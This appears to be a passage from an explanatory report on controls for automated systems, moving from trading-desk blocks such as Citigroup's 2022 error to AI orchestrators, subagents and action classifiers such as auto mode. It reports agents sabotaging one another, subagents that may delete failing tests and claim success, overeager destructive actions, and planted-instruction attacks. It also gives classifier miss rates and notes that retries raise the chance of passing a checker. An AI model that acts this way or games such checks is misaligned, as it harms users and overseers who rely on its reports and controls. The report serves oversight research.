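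The thresholds of China's circuit breaker were too close together. Once the index had fallen 5%, a further fall of two points would stop trading until the next day. In American markets, the first two halts are six points apart and each lasts only 15 minutes. The falls in China also had other causes. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. Chinese shares kept falling steeply after the breaker was removed.

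American experience has been more encouraging. The 7% halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Prices did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days before the time limit for the second halt. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though the exchanges run the mechanism they were judging.

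### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Halts restrict everyone in response to a problem somewhere in the market. It is better to stop a bad order inside the firm, and an error at Citigroup's London broker shows how attempts to do so can partly succeed and still fail. Two British regulators investigated the error. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds details about the warnings and the firm's earlier mistakes.

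On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order form had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of share index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 instead of the real one. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, which matched the figure the trader expected except for the sign. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

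A box then appeared with 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override most of them with one click, without reading the rest. The warning about the basket's total value should have been the most useful, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the value. The trader overrode the warnings, then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave a total of about $196 billion for what remained.

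The firm's controls stopped most of the basket at different points:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard blocks stopped them at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| Controls suspended them after they began trading | 242 | $163bn |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

These controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell about 4% in five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The trading algorithm was designed to spread each order over the day to get a good average price, which also limited how fast it sold. Without that limit, the firm would probably have sold far more.

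Monitoring did not stop the trades any sooner. The team that normally watched them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European markets fell, that desk called colleagues and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

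The trader noticed the error at 9:07 on a separate screen that showed the desk's overall position. The position should have been $1.075 billion above zero but was $800 million below and falling fast. Cancelling the basket took more than three minutes and several attempts. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

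### Why warnings are not blocks

The Prudential Regulation Authority distinguishes soft blocks, which an individual trader can override, from hard blocks, which the trader cannot. Of the 711 warnings, 65 were about hard blocks and the rest about soft ones. Both kinds appeared in one list, so a trader could easily dismiss them all as routine.

A soft block relies on the person who may have made the mistake to notice it. That is reasonable when an order is unusual but may well be right, since the trader often has information the system lacks. It is weak protection when the trader is sure of the order and has clicked through many such warnings before. A hard block doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it can stop a large order that the firm wants to place.

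A hard block meant only to stop enormous mistakes can be set high enough that it rarely interferes with ordinary work. Citigroup's New York desk blocked any basket worth more than $4 billion. That limit was 69 times the sale the London trader intended, and the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. The FCA concluded that such a block in London would have prevented the incident. New York had introduced its block in 2013, and London added one 11 days after the error.

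A limit also stops being hard if traders can change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed one maximum-value setting 985 times without the approval the firm's policy required. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold for this control from 5% to 15% during the turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. Only eight of the mistaken orders triggered the control.

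Hard blocks can also cause losses if they separate actions that belong together. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it into two orders, and entered one of them, for 2 million shares, before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed the price up. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system had not shown that the original two orders were linked, and it didn't list the largest problems first.

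### What regulators have asked for since

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks before trading, and many blocked any order that broke a limit from leaving the firm's internal gateway. The weaknesses were mostly in the people and procedures around the checks. Some firms had not made clear who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff didn't understand how the controls worked. Some firms also tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of conditions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would improve.

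ESMA's February 2026 guidance for national regulators (ESMA, 2026; full text available from the Dutch regulator AFM) makes hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. A block that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as hard, and traders must not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Overriding a soft block should require an active step, such as retyping the order's details, which would have given Citigroup's trader another chance to enter the number in the right box.

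To address the kind of error that ruined Knight, the guidance also calls for firms to apply limits to the original order, to each smaller order that an algorithm makes from it, and to the running total of the smaller orders. The limit on the running total catches an algorithm stuck in a loop.

ESMA acknowledges that the existing rules don't mention AI. Some firms now use neural networks or generative models to decide what to trade, and ordinary trading programs then carry out the decisions, often with no person in between. When setting their limits, firms should therefore consider the full range of signals such a model might produce. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a large, untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, but the EU reviews its list of such uses every year.

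A limit on order size works the same way whether a formula or a neural network produced the order, so the automatic checks should carry over well to neural networks. Human oversight is harder to extend, because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and a neural network is much harder to understand than a short list of trading rules.

### What other settings lack

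These checks can be simple because every order has the same few parts, and a program needs only microseconds to compare each part with a limit. A coding agent's command has no standard form, and it may start a script that does almost anything.

Market mistakes can also be measured in money. A broker can multiply price by quantity before sending an order to estimate how much money is at stake, then add up thousands of orders to get the firm's total position. That is how Citigroup's trader finally noticed the error. Nobody can calculate the harm from deleting a file or sending a misleading email in the same way, so a limit on such actions usually has to be based on their number, with trivial and disastrous actions counted equally.

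An order can reach an exchange only through a connection that the broker and the exchange control, and either can refuse it. Firms still have to put the same checks on every route. Citigroup had a hard block on orders sent directly to outside exchanges if they exceeded 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but not on orders sent through its trading algorithms. The mistaken basket went through the algorithms, and the FCA found that the same block there would have stopped every order in it. A software agent may have many more routes to the outside world, such as a web browser, a command line and other agents.

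Pausing is also unusually safe in a market, whereas a drone might crash if its motors stopped. The halts of August 2015 show that pausing trading can still cause problems. Exchanges can cancel some clearly mistaken trades, and regulators can fine a firm that neglects its controls.

Some actions outside markets share some of these features. When an agent makes payments through a single account, each payment has a standard form and a known value, and the agent's coordinator can limit payments much as a broker limits orders. The same agent's advice to a customer has no standard form or known value, so checking it requires judging what the words mean.

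## What does an orchestrator see of its subagents' work, and when?

The coordinator in this section is a language model acting as an orchestrator. It usually sees a summary of a subagent's work after the subagent has finished, whereas a broker's risk system receives every order before the exchange does.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a person asks an orchestrator to get an online shop ready for a sale, and the orchestrator has a subagent find out why the discount test fails and fix it. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, which documents how this works for Claude, the orchestrator starts the subagent with a written brief. The subagent also loads its own instructions and usually the project's, but it doesn't see the orchestrator's conversation with the person. If the person said earlier that no price may fall below cost, the orchestrator has to repeat this in the brief.

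The subagent then works in its own context. It might read 40 files, run the tests a dozen times and edit the code, but only its final message goes back to the orchestrator, which may shorten it further before reporting to the person. A variant called a fork starts with a copy of the whole conversation, so it isn't missing background, but the orchestrator still doesn't see its steps.

| Stage | What the orchestrator sees | What may already have changed |
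|---|---|---|
| Brief | All of it | Nothing |
| Work | Usually nothing | Files, databases, messages to other people |
| Report | The subagent's final message | Everything the subagent did |
| Checking | Whatever files or logs it opens | The same, plus any work that builds on it |

A subagent whose final message is "Fixed the discount calculation. All tests pass." may have corrected the calculation or deleted the failing test. The orchestrator could open the changed files to find out, but that would use up the context it was trying to save by delegating.

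The harness, the ordinary software that runs the models and carries out their commands, has access to much more of the subagents' work than the orchestrator does. Anthropic's harness labels each subagent's messages so that a developer's program can follow them in real time. A checker built into the harness can therefore stop a command that the orchestrator would never have seen.

People can examine a subagent's steps later only if the harness saves them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that logs changes to files but doesn't save its subagents' messages. A user could therefore undo a subagent's bad edit but couldn't find out why the subagent made it.

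### Effects that come before the report

A subagent's edit to a shared file takes effect immediately, and another subagent may use the new version before the orchestrator receives a report of the change. Emails and payments also go out before the report arrives.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes two ways to limit this. A subagent can have only tools for reading, like Claude Code's built-in Explore agent. It can also work in a separate copy of the code, called a worktree, so its edits don't affect the main version until someone merges them. Before the merge, the orchestrator can compare the two versions instead of relying on the subagent's report. But a worktree only separates code, so it doesn't stop a subagent from sending an email.

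OpenDev's early subagents had the same tools as the main agent, and they conflicted when a subagent and the main agent both tried to update the same to-do list. Bui now gives each subagent only the tools for its job. The planning subagent doesn't see descriptions of the tools for writing files, so it can't try to use them.

### Waiting for one subagent or running many

A Claude subagent runs in the background by default, and its report arrives in a later turn. The orchestrator waits only if its next step needs the report. Three subagents that need four, six and 20 minutes take 30 minutes if run one after another and 20 if run together.

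Running the subagents one at a time lets the orchestrator learn from each report before it writes the next brief. If it wrongly believes that the shop charges in dollars, the first report might correct this after four minutes, whereas three subagents started together would all work from the same mistake. When they run together, the orchestrator may also act on the first report while the slowest subagent is still changing things.

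Prices favour delegating to cheap models and reading little of their work. In June 2026 a developer guide from Noqta listed these prices for Anthropic's models:

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 |

Suppose a task requires reading 200,000 tokens. Reading them with Fable would cost $2. If Fable instead delegates the reading to Haiku with a 500-token brief and reads a 1,000-token report, the total is about 24 cents, counting each token once. But if Fable then reads all 200,000 tokens to check the report, the total rises to $2.24, more than if it had done the reading itself. Checking a tenth of the material would add 20 cents and keep most of the saving.

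Delegation can save money when a task requires a lot of reading. A guide on claudefa.st reports that Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 subagents reached 96% of the score at 46% of the cost on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research where each problem required about 31 million tokens of reading. On smaller tasks, splitting the work cost more than letting one model do all of it.

Cheap models such as Haiku are also faster, but even a strong model writes faster than a person can follow. In the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Martin describes, each agent wrote an average of about 19 tokens a second, counting any time it spent waiting. Most people read more slowly than that, so a person would struggle to keep up with even one agent.

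### False reports and missing facts

One of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments on groups of agents put a model in much the same position as an orchestrator. The model had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

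As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. If the scouts' work had not overlapped, even the best model would have had no reports to check against each other. An orchestrator that divides a task with no overlap between subagents therefore saves money but loses a way to catch false reports.

Honest agents can also fail to pass on important information. In another experiment, Anthropic gave four agents facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

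Those agents talked as equals and didn't report to an orchestrator. But a subagent's short report can leave out a decisive fact in the same way, particularly if the subagent doesn't know what the others have found. It might help if the orchestrator asked, in its brief, for any evidence against the subagent's conclusion.

### Does the check finish before the action?

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often orchestrators get an independent check before anyone acts. They built 1,890 tasks, each with an orchestrator and four subagents. One subagent had a goal that put the user at risk, and the other three worked in the user's interest. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had authorised.

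Eight models served as orchestrators in one or more of three harnesses (OpenCode, Pi and OpenClaw), for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts on final harm agreed fairly well with experts' on a sample of 96, scoring 0.72 out of 1.

| Harness | Independent check finished before action | Risk spread to later work | Orchestrator saw a safer answer |
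|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCode | 46.8% | 26.4% | 65.6% |
| Pi | 37.0% | 29.4% | 51.3% |
| OpenClaw | 19.0% | 34.1% | 20.0% |

Risk spread least in the harness with the most early checks. Across the 16 systems, those that checked more tended to spread less risk, though there were many exceptions (rank correlation −0.39). The contrast was sharpest in OpenClaw, where GLM-5.2 checked before acting in 62.7% of tasks and risk spread in 10.2%, while Minimax-M2.5 checked in 7.5% and risk spread in 56.8%.

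This doesn't prove that early checking caused the difference, because GLM-5.2 may check more often and also make better decisions in general. The comparison between harnesses is weaker still, because Mao and colleagues didn't test the same models in all three. Half of the OpenClaw systems used one of the two models that left the most harm in every harness that ran them.

Better evidence on timing comes from runs in which all four subagents replied and some of the evidence contradicted a reply. Risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. The harm remained at the end in 96.1% of cases where a dangerous action went through.

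Consulting all four subagents cut the share of tasks in which the orchestrator accepted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the spread of risk fell by only five percentage points. When a subagent recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Orchestrators gave weight to the model names and families shown beside the subagents, and hiding these labels was the most consistently helpful of the three defences Mao and colleagues tried.

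Another defence, tested with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, forced a check before any change. In OpenCode it improved most measures but raised the time per task from 153 seconds to 341, and the final harm score barely fell, from 17.6 to 17.3. In the other two harnesses the harm score rose by one point. In OpenClaw, where few safer answers reached the orchestrator, forced checking made six of the eight measures worse. So a check has to happen early and with the right evidence available.

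### Letting subagents report problems early

An orchestrator that hears nothing until the end will usually be too late to correct a mistake. Suppose a subagent works for 50 steps, something goes wrong at a random step, and a correction helps only within the next five. A final report arrives in time only if the problem starts in the last five steps, which happens 10% of the time. With *H* steps and a recovery window of *d* steps, the chance of a timely correction is at most

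**d / H**

so it shrinks as tasks get longer. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, derive this limit and propose that subagents pause and report whenever they run into trouble. The message describes the subagent's progress and what is blocking it, asks for a specific change, and includes the tool results that support the request. The orchestrator can then change the goal, tools or budget, or stop the subagent. If the subagent continues, it still remembers its earlier work.

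To test this, Feng and colleagues took a tool away from subagents at random moments. Subagents that could report the problem recovered 92% of the time, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. The researchers also had the orchestrator check in every five, ten or 20 steps. More frequent checks improved recovery but cost more, and in complete tasks the interruptions could lower the overall success rate. When the orchestrator waited for an error or the end of the run, it often missed problems that didn't produce an error message.

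On average, early reporting raised task success by 9.1% relative to the best alternative. Most of the gain came from GAIA2, a benchmark in which circumstances change during the task, for example when a reply to an email changes what the user needs. With one model, success on GAIA2 rose from 44.5% to 55.5%. On a set of software bugs, where less changes during the task, each of the three models gained only one percentage point.

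A missing tool is also easy for a subagent to notice. A subagent that has misunderstood its brief may not realise it has anything to report, and the risky subagents in Mao and colleagues' tasks had goals of their own. Early reporting therefore mainly helps with obstacles that the subagent recognises and is willing to mention.

A harness can catch some of the others. OpenDev compares each tool call with the last 20. If the same call appears three times, OpenDev skips it and warns the model. If the model repeats the call, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to continue. Bui added the pause, which the model can't bypass, because a model can ignore a warning.

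An early report also has to reach the other agents before they act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user, including some that had to place a group food order. More of the failed orders succeeded when an agent could not order until it had read its messages than when the orders were simply rerun.

### A thousand agents and one proof

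Anthropic's 1,000-agent run shows how much of its subagents' work an orchestrator can leave unread when a machine can check the result. The agents had to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2.

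The agents started with 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem and 59 milestones toward it. They also had the necessary definitions, the 47 lemmas from the earlier effort and a one-sentence sketch of the route. Anthropic told one lead agent to split up the work and assign it to 999 helpers, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. It gave them no other guidance on how to organise themselves. After the start, the only prompts were 19 automatic messages from the harness, which gave the lead its remaining time and encouraged it to continue.

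Each agent had its own sandbox on a separate virtual machine, with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection was to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. Anthropic had earlier put whole teams on one shared machine, but at about 100 agents it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

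The larger team's agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database, which was enough for the lead to follow the project's state without reading the proofs. Losing track of that state had ruined early attempts in the previous effort. The researcher and agents solved that problem with Prove2Me, a platform built for mathematics that showed which statements still needed a proof.

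Three automatic checks covered different risks. The classifier screened commands and edits, and could prevent a harmful action if it judged the action correctly. The offline monitor reviewed actions without delaying them. A grader used Lean to check each proof that a helper submitted to the main version of the project.

Thanks to the grader, the lead didn't need to trust its helpers' reports about the mathematics. A helper might have guessed, misunderstood its task or tried many bad ideas first, but none of that matters if every step of the final proof is valid. The lead also couldn't have read all the work, because the team's combined output would have filled a million-token context in less than a minute. The finished proof was a seventh as long as the earlier one but still ran to about 1.9 million lines, which would take a person more than 500 hours to read at one line a second.

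This only works if people state the goal correctly. If a definition were wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so someone still has to check the definitions and the 60 statements carefully. That is far less work than checking the proof. Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is readable or whether an agent misbehaved while writing it, so the run also needed the classifier and the monitor.

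### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Most software can't be proved correct this neatly, so its developers rely on tests. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. In nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, at a cost of just under $20,000.

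The agents had no orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, worked in its own container, merged its changes and moved on to the next task. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment, because agents with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added an automatic check to prevent this.

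The agents got stuck when they began compiling the Linux kernel. Earlier, each had worked on a different failing test, but the kernel was a single test that either passed or failed. All 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve those files, so different agents could work on different bugs without an orchestrator to divide the work.

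The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including a notoriously hard one. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations turned off. For one part of starting Linux on common PC processors, the agents couldn't make the code small enough, so their compiler called GCC instead. A test of whether Linux starts doesn't reveal either weakness.

Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, warns that when tests pass, it is easy to assume the job is done, though it rarely is. He is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never verified themselves. The cost of checking makes this tempting. The agents wrote the compiler for 20 cents a line. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and checks 300 lines an hour would double that cost and need about 333 hours to check the whole compiler.

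### When a machine can't grade the result

Automatic checks help a coordinator less when the goal is a matter of taste. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some teams organised themselves, some had set roles, and some had a "CEO" agent that gave the others assignments. The arrangement made little difference, and all three kinds of team produced bad games that were hard to understand and didn't run at human speed.

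Simple measures of progress were misleading too. Among the older models, larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed changes. A team of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes and left most of them open. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, but largely because each agent stayed in its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. An orchestrator that looked only at the merge rate couldn't tell whether a successful team had worked together or mostly separately.

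Agreement between subagents can also mislead an orchestrator. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose exactly the same name for their branch of the code. When five copies of one model agree, the orchestrator has far fewer than five independent opinions. Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from a model of the same family, but in 3.3% when it came from another family. A mixed team may therefore be easier to correct.

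Badly coordinated briefs can set agents against one another. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program and told each to translate it into a different language, without mentioning the others. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unresolved after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force. An orchestrator that had written all three briefs could have noticed that they conflicted before any work began, instead of perhaps learning of it from the final reports four hours later.

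A coordinator is more useful when the agents mainly need to divide something that it can count. Paliskara and colleagues found that appointing a leader and stating clear priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. But in all four settings they tested, a group of agents each serving one user did worse than a single agent serving everyone.

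## Can a fast automated checker stand in for the slow coordinator?

A coordinator who can't approve actions as fast as they arrive can decide in advance what to allow and have software check each action before it runs, as the classifier did in the 1,000-agent run. In this section the coordinator is usually a person using a coding agent. The checker combines fixed rules with a language model, which is often cheaper than the model doing the work.

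### One command, several checks

A layered checker runs its fastest test first. Fixed rules compare an action with a list, which takes milliseconds at most, and settle the clear cases, such as letting an agent read a file. If the rules don't settle a case, the action waits while a small model judges it. If the small model's judgment is uncertain, a stronger model or a person decides.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker of this kind and the incidents that led to it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by name and tried to delete them. In auto mode, the command would go through these steps:

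1. The rules don't settle it, because a deletion on a shared server is neither a harmless read nor an edit inside the project folder.
2. A model gives a quick yes-or-no verdict. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking, so it flags the command.
3. The same model looks again and reasons step by step. The request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. It blocks the command.
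4. The agent receives the refusal and the reason. It can look for a safer way, such as showing the user a list of branches to choose from.
5. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

Turan tested a guard with a simulated reviewer. The guard uses rules to score the clear cases and a small model to score the rest, but no escalation threshold worked well on his mostly difficult actions. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too. Turan counted a missed disaster as 50 times as bad as an escalation, so escalating was the better choice whenever an action had more than a 2% chance of being disastrous, and the model could rarely rule out a risk that small.

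### The Simplex architecture

Engineers used a similar arrangement long before language models. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for machines whose best control software was too complex to verify. It pairs the complex controller with a simpler one that performs worse but has been verified. The complex controller runs the machine, and a switch hands control to the simple one while it can still bring the machine to safety. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which had an advanced flight control program and a simpler one based on the older 747's.

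Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres a second, and its simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, the drone travels another metre between checks, so the simple controller has to take over when the wall is 11 metres away. A switch that waited until the drone was five metres away would detect the danger too late for the drone to stop.

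Auto mode's simple controller is to refuse the action, which is usually safe for a software agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also refuses an action if the check returns no verdict, for example because it timed out. But nobody has a formula for which deletions a user would regret, as engineers do for a drone's braking distance, so auto mode has to use a language model as its switch. Nobody can verify that model the way Sha's engineers verified their switch.

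### What auto mode checks

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It was meant for people who would otherwise suffer approval fatigue or turn off permission prompts.

Three kinds of action skip the classifier. Some can't change anything, such as searching files. Others match a narrow rule the user has written, though auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any program. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. The classifier judges the rest, including most shell commands, making web requests, editing files outside that folder and launching subagents.

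The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, which may contain hostile text. A separate probe scans that output and warns the agent about anything that looks like a planted instruction. Without the explanations and tool output, the classifier lacks some context. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

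The classifier is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This rule is aimed mainly at overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve.

### How often it makes mistakes

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

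| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The full check therefore catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. The reasoning step raises the miss rate because it reviews only flagged actions and sometimes clears overeager ones, but it also removes about 95% of the false alarms. The quick verdict alone would block one harmless action in 12, compared with one in 250 for both steps.

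The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 examples, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may well be worse at catching those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

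Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what would happen otherwise. Anthropic calls auto mode a big improvement for people who would let the agent do anything, but arguably a step back for those who check every action carefully. Few people seem to be in the second group. Anthropic reported in August that paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and that auto mode's block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

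Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

An outside test was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% across 128 ambiguous scenarios in running software systems. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design, even though editing one settings file can do as much damage as a command in some projects. The scenarios were chosen to be hard, so 81% doesn't describe ordinary use, but the test does show that a low miss rate for the classifier is weak evidence about actions it never sees.

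### Checking what passes between agents

Subagents make consent harder to judge. If an orchestrator tells a subagent to delete some files, that instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so the deletion looks authorised to anyone who sees only the subagent's session. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request and refuse the delegation.

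The classifier also judges the subagent's actions one by one, then reviews them all together before the report goes back, because hostile text the subagent read may have caused it to act against the user. If this final review finds a problem, the classifier adds a warning to the report but still sends it. The actions have already taken effect by then, so this last check is an after-the-fact review.

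Anthropic warns that an orchestrator may trust a subagent's report more than the web page it is based on, simply because the report comes from its own team. Claude Code now also has the classifier review each message between agents before delivering it.

### Changes since the launch

For two weeks Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented dangerous actions inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

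The classifier also checks whether a command would discard unsaved work, and it should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. By November 2026 auto mode was the standard setting for interactive work on every plan, and its default classifier was Claude Sonnet 5, a newer version of the model it started with. Anthropic still recommends that people review sensitive operations themselves.

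### Other developers' checkers

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, in which a second Codex agent reviews its requests to do anything outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user would have been interrupted 720 times without the reviewer.

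The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's test. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier, because OpenAI's examples were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for using a separate reviewer. An agent that has to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval rule as an obstacle, while the reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

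According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer reads tool output and the agent's messages to the user, which Anthropic's classifier does not. The reviewer can therefore check whether the agent looked up a job number. But when Anthropic gave its classifier this extra material, it got worse at spotting overeager actions. Codex also stops after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Such limits matter because an agent that keeps trying has several chances to get an action approved. If each attempt at an overeager action had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time.

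Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 scenarios in which outside content contained hostile instructions. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer, so the reviewer stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Attacks on Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time without auto mode and never with it. The classifier had almost nothing left to stop, so the result reflects the models' own resistance to attack more than the classifier's effectiveness.

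The code editor Cursor has the same layers. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on an approved list run immediately, others run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier judges the rest. The classifier can open files before deciding, so it can read a setup script before the agent runs it, which a tired user often doesn't do.

Some systems rely on rules and people alone. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* by default lets agents read anything but requires the user's approval for every change or deletion. Google's *Policy engine* for its Gemini coding tool lets administrators allow, forbid or require approval for commands based on how they begin. These rules are predictable, but every action they mark for approval goes back to the reviewer's queue.

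### A million actions

The hundred subordinates that each act every five seconds would take a million actions in about 14 hours. If one action in 10,000 is overeager, a checker with auto mode's error rates stops 83 of the 100 overeager actions and lets 17 through. It also blocks about 4,000 harmless actions, so only one blocked action in 49 is overeager. Sending every blocked action to a person would be intolerable, because reviewing them at 30 an hour would take about 136 hours. Auto mode can tolerate this many false alarms because a blocked agent usually just tries something else.

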